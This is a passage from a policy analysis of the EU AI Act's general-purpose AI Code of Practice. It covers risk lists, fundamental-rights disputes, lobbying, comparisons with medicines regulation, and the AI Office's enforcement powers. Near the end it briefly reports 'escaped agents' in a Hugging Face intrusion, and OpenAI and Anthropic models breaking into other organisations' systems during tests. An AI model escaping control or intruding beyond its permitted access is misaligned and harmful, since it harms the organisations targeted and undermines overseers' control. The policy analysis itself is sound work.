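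In December 2024, Hugging Face proposed instead that independent researchers study the more likely harms, with developers supplying reliable information and putting the findings into practice. It expected this to cover more risks at a lower cost to developers. By March 2025 it was also asking the drafters to move weapons, manipulation and loss of control to the list of other risks, at least until the Code's next review. That would have left only cyber offence on the mandatory list.

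That is much closer to what industry wanted, and Hugging Face is itself a company whose business depends on open models. It argued that small developers could not show they had been careful about risks that scientists had no agreed way of measuring, whereas large ones had the resources to produce evidence that looked relevant. There is indeed no agreed test for extreme loss of control, but moving a risk to another list does not make it easier to measure.

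### How the list of risks changed

The drafters reorganised the list in every version:

| Version | Risks every signatory had to treat as systemic | Where risks to fundamental rights stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination was one of the six, and privacy was among the further examples |
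| Second draft, December 2024 | A group of "selected systemic risks" | Fundamental rights appeared among "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | "Other types of risks for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four, now called specified systemic risks | One of five broad types of risk that a signatory must consider |

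The ranking therefore began with the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, although most of the protest came after the third draft. The first draft did not list every harm to rights either. Its list omitted child-abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and the draft asked for advice on how to treat them.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives two reasons for the shorter list. The drafters wanted to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed" by other laws or by the Act's rules for AI systems.

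The lower list was not entirely optional, although critics often described it that way. Under the third draft, a signatory had to assess another systemic risk if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the company itself judged whether a risk met those conditions. In their summary of changes, the drafters encouraged the critics' reading by referring to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

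Signatories had to define an unacceptable level of risk for each of the four selected risks, but not for those on the lower list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that outside evaluators had to examine only the risks the company had selected. If a company decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model, no outside evaluator had to check that decision.

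### The letters of March 2025

Eight people who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen that became public on 25 March 2025. They wrote that they had never intended assessments of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary, and they urged her to reject the Code if necessary. The eight included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the law, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. Five of them were sitting members of the Parliament, from four political groups.

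They argued that the drafters had confused how a model qualifies for the systemic-risk class with which risks its provider must assess. A model qualifies because of its capabilities or reach. Once it does, they said, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights, even if no advanced capability causes the risk.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's-rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, supported them in a separate letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society’s urgent warning*. They also rejected the idea that the Code could simply build on developers' existing safety policies. They found only one policy, among those the drafters had cited, that aimed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child-abuse content.

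The negotiators' legal argument is weaker than their standing suggests. Article 3(65) ties the risk itself, not just the class of models, to high-impact capabilities, and negotiators cannot change the text they agreed on by writing about it a year after the vote. Their best evidence is recital 110, which lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy among the ways these models could pose systemic risks.

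The two passages are compatible if harms to rights can be systemic risks but do not qualify automatically. On that reading, the drafters could reasonably ask whether a given bias was specific to advanced models. They had less reason to settle that question in advance for four risks and leave each company to answer it for the rest.

### Are these harms better handled in products?

There is a good argument for dealing with discrimination in the finished product. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the score, and the model's developer may know none of these. Hugging Face had itself questioned how discrimination related to anything measurable in a model outside a particular use.

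But the drafters did not apply this reasoning consistently. They kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, although it also depends heavily on the product, as Microsoft pointed out.

The other laws also leave gaps, which CDT went through one by one:

- **The Act's rules for AI systems.** The strictest rules cover only high-risk uses, so a biased model in a product outside those categories may escape them. Even for high-risk products, the maker has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. CDT argued that this leaves out a bias in the underlying model, which the product's maker usually cannot retrain.
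- **The General Data Protection Regulation.** Regulators decide case by case whether a model itself contains personal data.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It covers the largest platform companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

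CDT added that, under the third draft, developers did not have to tell product makers how they had checked their training data for bias. The maker of a hiring tool would have been responsible for bias it lacked the information to find.

The drafters' case has become weaker since the Omnibus postponed the rules that were supposed to deal with harms from high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

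Some discrimination is also hard to detect by examining any single product. Suppose ten employers use different hiring tools, and each tool wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is one in ten billion. If all ten run on the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Real tools would fall somewhere in between. Each employer would see the same error rate in both cases, so only someone comparing the products could tell that they were all rejecting the same people. Hugging Face called for research on this sort of problem, the combined effect of biases from different uses of one model.

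Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for engines instead of certifying each type of car built around them. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because EU rules also require approval for each type of car. But this supports checking both the model and the product, as most of the critics wanted.

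### Do documented harms meet the Act's definition?

CDT's main example of discrimination was a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the speaker. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted about 69 percent of the speakers of African American English and 62 percent of the speakers of standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 28 percent of the first group and 23 percent of the second.

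This bias may fit even the strict definition, which requires a systemic risk to arise from advanced capabilities. Larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. CDT used this finding to argue that some rights harms meet the definition. A model's developer could also pass the bias on to thousands of products at once.

This argument has three weak points. First, small, old models showed the prejudice too, so a company could argue that it is not specific to the most advanced ones. Second, the dialect is American, and someone would have to show a comparable effect on people in the EU. Third, the defendants were imaginary, and no court sentenced anyone on a model's advice. The study measured a tendency in the models, much as a laboratory test measures a dangerous ability. Some of the evidence for such harms and for the weapons risks is therefore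 of the same kind, although critics called the harms "actual" and the weapons risks "speculative".

Child-abuse imagery is the opposite case, because the harm is undisputed but fits the definition poorly. In a 2023 report that CDT Europe cited, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 criminal under British law.

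People could make such images on a home computer with freely available image generators. Developers had trained these generators with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so Article 55 would not have covered them. A more advanced model might produce the same material for many more people, and the two letters argued that reach is enough to make a risk systemic. But if the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, a harm that much weaker models also cause probably falls outside the definition, however severe it is.

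Privacy is an intermediate case. CDT Europe cited research showing that models memorise more of their training data as they grow, so a more capable model may be more likely to repeat someone's personal details. But not every such leak would have a significant impact on the Union market.

### What a signatory must now do about discrimination

The final Code is somewhat stricter than the third draft because it requires signatories to assess what the draft left to "potential consideration". Besides the four specified risks, Appendix 1 lists five broad types of risk that repeat the Act's wording: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories have to work through all five types, and discrimination is one of the Code's examples.

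A company whose new model will probably be used in hiring tools and in software for benefits offices has to ask whether the model could discriminate and then decide whether that risk is systemic. A bias against a large group that grows with the model's abilities and appears in every product built on the model could well be systemic, while a small bias that appears in one language and that product makers can easily correct may not be.

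If the company decides that the risk of discrimination is systemic, it must assess that risk much like the four specified risks, although the Code requires measurable tiers only for those four. If the company decides that the risk is not systemic, the safety chapter does not require it to test further for discrimination, but it must still describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified the model's systemic risks.

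A company that ruled out discrimination before release may still have to report it afterwards because, as CDT pointed out, the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The company would then have new evidence to consider in its next assessment.

In a public statement in July 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. The statement does not change the Code, and a signatory can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it will need a better reason than that discrimination is not one of the four.

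Safeguards against the four risks can also affect people's rights. CDT Europe warned that a filter against biological weapons might block legitimate science, and pointed out that every election campaign tries to persuade people. It wanted narrower definitions and an explicit commitment to free expression. Where possible, it preferred safeguards that respond to suspicious behaviour rather than to the content of a conversation. For example, a developer could investigate a user who repeatedly tries to get around the model's refusals, without blocking every student who asks how a virus spreads.

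Nobody seems to have measured whether work on catastrophic risks has taken staff or money away from work on discrimination. The drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list, but the drafting history doesn't show that they had to do so to make room for the other four risks. They could have kept all five, though this would have meant more work for the companies they wanted to sign the code.

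## Are the duties too weak to count as precaution?

Some critics say the duties are weak even for the four risks on the Code's list, because the Code sets out a procedure for managing risk but no standard of safety. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can release the model without outside approval.

### A procedure without a safety standard

Suppose two companies each have a model that completes a simulated attack on a hospital network in 3 of 10 attempts. The first company set its limit at 2 in 10, so it has to add safeguards. The second set its limit at 5 in 10 and can release the model as it is. Both companies set measurable limits in advance. The second company would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, but the Code contains no figure that would prove the choice wrong.

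A model's safety score also depends on how the company combines its test results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which they sorted under the Code's four risks. They put each item to the models in several reworded forms and inside a simulated work task. When they counted only the worst answer to each item instead of the average, the models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

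The overall score also depends on how much weight the user gives to a model's capability, which lowers the score because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 55 gets 80 if capability has no weight, 60 if the two count equally and 45 if only capability counts. A company that chooses its own method could choose the weighting that gives its model the highest score.

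The European Commission's text also lets a company estimate a risk with a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", but the company must support the estimate with test results and a detailed justification.

The developer of a "similarly safe" model is exempt from outside evaluation before release, and need not give independent evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report. It can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If each of six successive models scored two points higher on a hacking test than the one before, every step might look minor, but the sixth would be 12 points above the original. It is unclear whether the Code allows such a chain. A reference model released after the Code appeared must have completed the full assessment, and the AI Office could insist that an assessment with exempted parts does not count.

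The other exception to outside evaluation, in Appendix 3.5, is for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. A company might find nobody because few people have the skills, or because it offered poor terms. It has to explain the failure in its report, so the AI Office would have to work out which reason applied.

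The AI Office may not see a model's test results until millions of people are already using the model. The company must settle its general framework at least two weeks before release, but its report on the model itself is due only when the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it sends its reasons for the release without delay.

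This detail applies only to companies that have signed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so companies that haven't signed have no official technical benchmark.

### Where the duties have force

The Code requires more than paperwork, because a signatory may proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable. This rule has no exception for a company whose rival has already released an equally dangerous model, although a company could try to write one into its own criteria for acceptable risk.

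A signatory must also run quick tests during development, at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the computation used in training doubles. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests determine whether the company must test more extensively. A company that sees a sudden jump in hacking ability halfway through training cannot wait until launch to address it.

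A company's testing methods must be at least state of the art, which limits how far it can choose easy tests. Suppose a model solves a task in 20 percent of attempts. If the company gives the model five attempts and counts any success, the figure rises to about 67 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. The Code requires tests to match what likely attackers can do, so a company that reported only the single-attempt figure would have trouble defending it if attackers could try as often as they liked.

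Outside evaluators who test a model after its release also have some protection. A signatory may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. A company that set a very generous limit would risk outsiders saying so publicly.

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, judges the Code more prescriptive than earlier international commitments, under which companies promised to manage risks but had much more freedom to decide how. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) calls the Code a powerful incentive for safer practices. The nine experts who led the drafting of the Safety & Security chapter give their own work stronger praise. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they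 call it "the best framework of its kind in the world", while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

The drafters also admitted a gap in whistleblower protection. This matters because the AI Office relies heavily on what companies tell it, and an employee may be the only person who knows that a report is misleading. Earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions, but the final text mainly refers to the existing EU directive. Soder and Prović think the directive would probably not protect staff in the United States, where many of the largest developers are. The drafters recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

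### What companies have promised so far

Developers' published safety policies give some idea of how they use their discretion. At least 12 companies had published or announced such policies by late 2025, according to an expert update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The update also cites research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing their models' weights.

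*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

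| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every promise counted in the last column had already been made by at least one company, which answers the objection that the criteria are unrealistic. Even so, the best existing practices score only 39 percent on risk analysis, perhaps because the methods are still immature.

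All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Several compared their models' risks with those of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. This supports the complaint about self-set criteria fairly directly, because the Code lets these companies choose their own criteria.

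But the Code addresses several of the faults that Stelling and colleagues found. Most companies had almost nothing on looking for unknown risks, and the Code requires open-ended testing. Some had weakened their promises without explaining why, and the Code requires a record of how and why a policy changed. Few had a senior executive in charge of risk, and the arrangement the Code accepts as compliant includes one who does not also run product development.

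Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, not how well they kept those promises, so the scores do not measure compliance with the Code. They acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. They also used published documents, but signatories must give the AI Office unredacted versions. Meta has since published a much fuller policy.

Nobody seems to have published a score for how far these policies meet the final Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched extracts from more than a dozen companies' documents to the third draft, but states that the result does not indicate legal compliance. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers' use of outside testers with the final Code, and its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did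 the same for their efforts to bring out a model's full abilities.

Whether a developer signed the Code is a poor guide to how its models behave. In the index by Emmerson and colleagues, Mistral, which signed the whole Code, scored 17.9 out of 100 overall, the lowest of nine developers. Meta, which refused to sign, scored 33.9. Mistral's low score does not show that it broke any commitment. A model that readily answers dangerous questions but knows little about weapons may score badly and still be less dangerous than a better-behaved but far more capable one.

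### How the EU approves medicines and pesticides

The EU uses a much stricter form of precaution for some products. Before selling a new medicine, a company must test it in the laboratory and then usually in clinical trials, which also need permission. For most innovative medicines, the European Medicines Agency assesses the results and the European Commission decides whether to authorise the product. For pesticides, the EU must approve the active substance, and national authorities must then authorise each product that contains it.

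| | New medicine | Pesticide | Model under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | Mainly the company | Mainly the company | The company, normally with outside evaluators |
| What the company must show | The benefits outweigh the risks | No harmful effect on human health and no unacceptable effect on the environment | Systemic risks are acceptable under criteria that the company chose and justified |
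| Who decides before sale | The Commission, on the agency's advice | EU and national authorities | The company |
| What happens if the evidence is inadequate | Normally no sale | Normally no sale | The company must allow for the uncertainty, but may still judge the risk acceptable |

In every regime in the table, the company does much of its own testing, so self-testing alone does not make a regime weak. The Court of Justice accepted self-testing for pesticides in *Blaise*. The differences that matter are whether a public authority sets the standard and whether the product stays off the market until the authority is satisfied.

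Strong precaution forbids a company from releasing a model until it has proved the model safe. Moderate precaution requires the company to investigate the risk, justify its decision and accept later review, but a lack of proof does not by itself stop the release. Article 55 and the Code are moderate. They still count as precaution, because most experts think precaution does not require a ban or a reversed burden of proof.

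Strong precaution would also be hard to apply to AI models. If testers run a model *n* times without a dangerous answer, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million gives dangerous help, they would need about three million test conversations without a failure. Those conversations would also have to resemble what real attackers try, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

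Medicines regulators do not require perfect safety either. They authorise cancer drugs with severe side effects because the disease is worse, and they can approve a drug for an urgent need on incomplete data if the company promises to supply the rest. An AI regulator would also have to weigh a model's benefits, but these vary across thousands of uses, whereas a medicines regulator usually considers a particular disease and group of patients.

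The EU could adopt a rule much stricter than the Code without requiring anyone to prove that a model is harmless. For example, a developer might have to send its full report 30 days before release, and the AI Office could delay the model only if it found a serious concern.

### Did lobbying weaken the Code?

Some campaigners think the Code would have been stricter if companies had influenced it less. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl published an investigation based on insider interviews and lobby papers. Kroet covered it in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

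The evidence of unequal access is quite strong. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, model developers attended special workshops with the experts who led the drafting, and American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, these organisations submitted questions through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

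The two groups also objected to the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reported in June 2025 that the groups had taken this to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025). But insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. A professor the groups interviewed said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic.

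Shortly before the code was published, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society also alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. That would have given those companies a chance other participants did not have to influence the final wording.

Access does not prove influence, so it helps to compare what companies asked for with what changed:

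| Subject | What companies wanted | What the drafters did |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Google and Microsoft, in identical words, wanted it off the mandatory list | Moved it in the third draft, then partly strengthened the wider duty to consider rights |
| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Google and Microsoft objected to them | Replaced them in the third draft with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
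| Early assessment of each model | Microsoft objected to a deadline soon after notification | Dropped that deadline in the final text |
| Outside evaluation | Google and Microsoft wanted it to be optional | Kept it, with two exceptions |
| Harmful manipulation | Microsoft wanted it off the list | Kept it |

The identical wording on discrimination is Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence. It suggests that the two companies coordinated, and the next draft gave them what they wanted. But the drafters offered their own legal reasons, and they could have found the companies' argument convincing on its merits.

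The claim is only partly convincing for the safety chapter as a whole. The companies failed to win a concession on outside evaluation, which would have been one of the most valuable. A representative of a non-profit working on AI governance told the two groups that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final text has ten, but some may have been merged rather than dropped.

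Companies also had leverage because they could refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that some people in the EU measured the Code's success by how many large American companies signed it, which let companies threaten to refuse. They argued that the Commission could instead give a stricter code general validity without the companies' agreement. The Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to approve a code by formal act, so this option is no longer available.

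### Does the Act give false confidence?

Kristina Khutsishvili, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, thinks the problem is conceptual. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) argues that lawmakers treated "systemic risk" as a settled idea when experts still disagree about it. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, but nobody can reliably assign probabilities to many of the harms in question. She also says lawmakers assumed, without demonstrating it, that more capable models create more systemic risk. If regulators treat the risk as a technical property of the model, they will favour technical checks and neglect the institutions that determine whether anyone is harmed.

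This criticism is partly unfair to the law. The passage she quotes from recital 110 mentions misuse, access to tools and how a company releases its model. The Code's list of risk sources also includes the number and motives of potential attackers, the balance between attack and defence, and the vulnerability of potential targets. A legal definition also doesn't have to match scientific usage. She notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "general-purpose AI" for a future system that could quickly learn to do well in any task environment, but a developer can tell which of today's models the Act covers.

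Her point about institutions is better, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. A signatory could carry out every safety measure in the Code while hospitals remained just as easy to attack by other means.

The reports could also create false confidence. One company may write "moderate" after months of careful experiments, while another may write it because its staff could not agree. A busy official who sees the same word in both reports could easily assume that both companies measured the same thing.

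Khutsishvili wants policymakers to treat such categories as provisional and revise them as knowledge improves. The EU can already do some of this, because the Commission can change the computing threshold and the AI Office reviews the Code regularly. Changing the definition of systemic risk would take new legislation.

### Can the duties be both too speculative and too weak?

The complaint that the duties regulate speculative harms seems to contradict the complaint that they are too weak. Someone who sees no good reason to think a harm such as extreme loss of control could happen cannot consistently complain that companies do too little to prevent it.

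But the two complaints can be about different risks. A critic might think that the evidence for extreme loss of control is too weak to justify expensive tests, and also that the Code is too lenient about cyber offence, where models have already taken part in real intrusions. The same four-part list and the same freedom to set criteria apply to both risks.

Both complaints can also be true of a single duty if it costs a lot and achieves little. In the earlier invented example, testing and reporting cost €5 million a year and reduced the chance of a €100 billion disaster by a fiftieth, so the duty paid for itself only if the yearly chance was above 0.25 percent. If adding an independent review before release raised the yearly cost to €8 million and the total reduction to a twentieth, the break-even probability would fall to 0.16 percent. The stricter duty would then be easier to justify against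 an uncertain risk, even though it costs more.

Ignorance about a risk can also produce both complaints. If nobody can estimate how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is, sceptics will call the risk speculative. Lawmakers will also find it hard to set a numerical limit for the risk and may leave that to the companies, which safety researchers object to.

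## Can the AI Office enforce the duties?

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from a model provider, test the model, require the provider to change or withdraw it, and impose fines. These powers formally belong to the Commission. The office's ability to act on a risk that has not yet caused harm depends on how much evidence each power requires.

### From a letter to a recall

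The Commission can take the first enforcement step, requesting information, without evidence of danger. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it may ask for the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the provider must answer.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk". Suspicion is a low standard, but requiring the risk to be concrete and identifiable should exclude a general fear that AI will somehow go wrong.

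Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, evaluators can ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. This is sensible, since a company that could read the test questions could train its next model to pass.

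The third step is to demand changes. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

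A provider may be able to end the matter sooner by offering its own safeguards, which the Commission can then make binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum for companies that ignore a request for information, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for ignoring a request as for breaking the duties. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and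 give the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The July regulation also allows urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before the Commission has opened any proceedings. A company might challenge this power in court. The Act authorised the Commission to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining providers, and blocking a product seems to go beyond that.

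| Step | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Request information | A need to check compliance |
| Evaluate the model | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Require safeguards | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose urgent interim measures | An apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage |
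| Impose a fine | An intentional or negligent breach |

### What the evidence test means for unproven risks

The Act does not define a "serious and substantiated concern". In ordinary language, the possible harm would have to be grave and the Commission would need evidence that others could check, but nobody would need to have been harmed already. Suppose the office's evaluators give a model 20 known flaws in hospital software, and it exploits 14 of them despite its safeguards. That would probably be enough, even if no criminal had ever used the model.

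The AI Office would find it harder to substantiate a concern about biological weapons, because written tests are a poor predictor of performance in the laboratory and a trial like the one in Boston takes months. Extreme loss of control would be harder still, because there is no agreed test for it. The power to demand safeguards is therefore easiest to use against cyber offence, the least speculative of the four risks, and hardest to use against loss of control, the most speculative.

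Fines, by contrast, depend on a breach. A company that never examined whether its model could help make a weapon would have broken Article 55 even if the model turned out to be useless for that purpose. So when a risk is unproven, the office can punish a failure to investigate it much more easily than it can demand a particular safeguard. The Commission cannot impose safeguards based on a scenario alone, though an industry critic could reasonably complain about the cost of the investigations.

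The Commission's general power to ask for compliance under Article 93 covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to make a company carry out a missing safety test. It would have to fine the company or test the model itself. Read literally, Article 93 also lets the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it needs to ask for a better filter. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because proportionality requires stronger reasons for a more drastic measure.

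### A small office

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. Other counts from 2026 are similar. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which would enlarge the office by about a quarter, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

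The office supervises more than 30 companies that make general-purpose models, including some of the largest in the world. The Omnibus has also given it many AI systems to oversee. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The compliance and safety teams now have 72 people between them.

The position is a little better than these figures suggest, because far fewer companies make models with systemic risk. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who estimated that about 35 people work on enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. But one case can take a lot of work. METR's three investigators needed six days at OpenAI to examine just part of the Hugging Face incident.

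The AI Office can get outside help with enforcement. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The office also has a whistleblower tool, which partly provides the reporting channel that the Code's drafters recommended. Companies that build products on a model can complain if they think its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

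Few people are qualified to test the most advanced models, and many of them have probably worked with the developers. When the Commission appoints an outside evaluator, it must take into account any contracts the evaluator has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is good, but it may leave the AI Office with few evaluators to choose from.

An even more basic problem before August was that the Commission could not demand access to models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered to let the Commission use its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The Commission can now demand access, although it does not seem to have done so yet.

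### The first requests

Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and to Henna Virkkunen. As Soares reported, they asked the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the rules would lose credibility if it never imposed penalties. Touzet, whose organisation was among the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

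The timing was delicate because the Commission had just announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, and President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. In its guidance, the Commission called informal talks with providers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if talks were not enough.

The AI Office used the first of those powers within a month. A law-firm note published by Mondaq dates the first requests for information to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies.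 The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

There was also some confusion about whether companies had to reply to the August requests, because Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems that the office supervises, the Act allows a company to ignore a simple request but not a formal decision. Article 91, which governs models, doesn't make this distinction. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider fails to do so. The requests were therefore binding despite their title.

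Not all of the requests were about catastrophes. According to Mondaq, one set covered model security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. In Mätzler's slightly different account, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. On either account, the figure of 30 is weak evidence of how many companies had to explain how they deal with systemic risk.

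### The response to the escaped agents

The Commission was slower to respond publicly to the Hugging Face intrusion. In late July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". On 1 September a Commission spokesman said only that it took the matter very seriously and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

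The Commission's tone had hardened by mid-September. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. He added that the Commission was building its own secure test environments. In October, Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

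Some outlets prematurely called this an investigation, for example in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In Dublin, Virkkunen mentioned security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August, so she may well have been describing the original letters.

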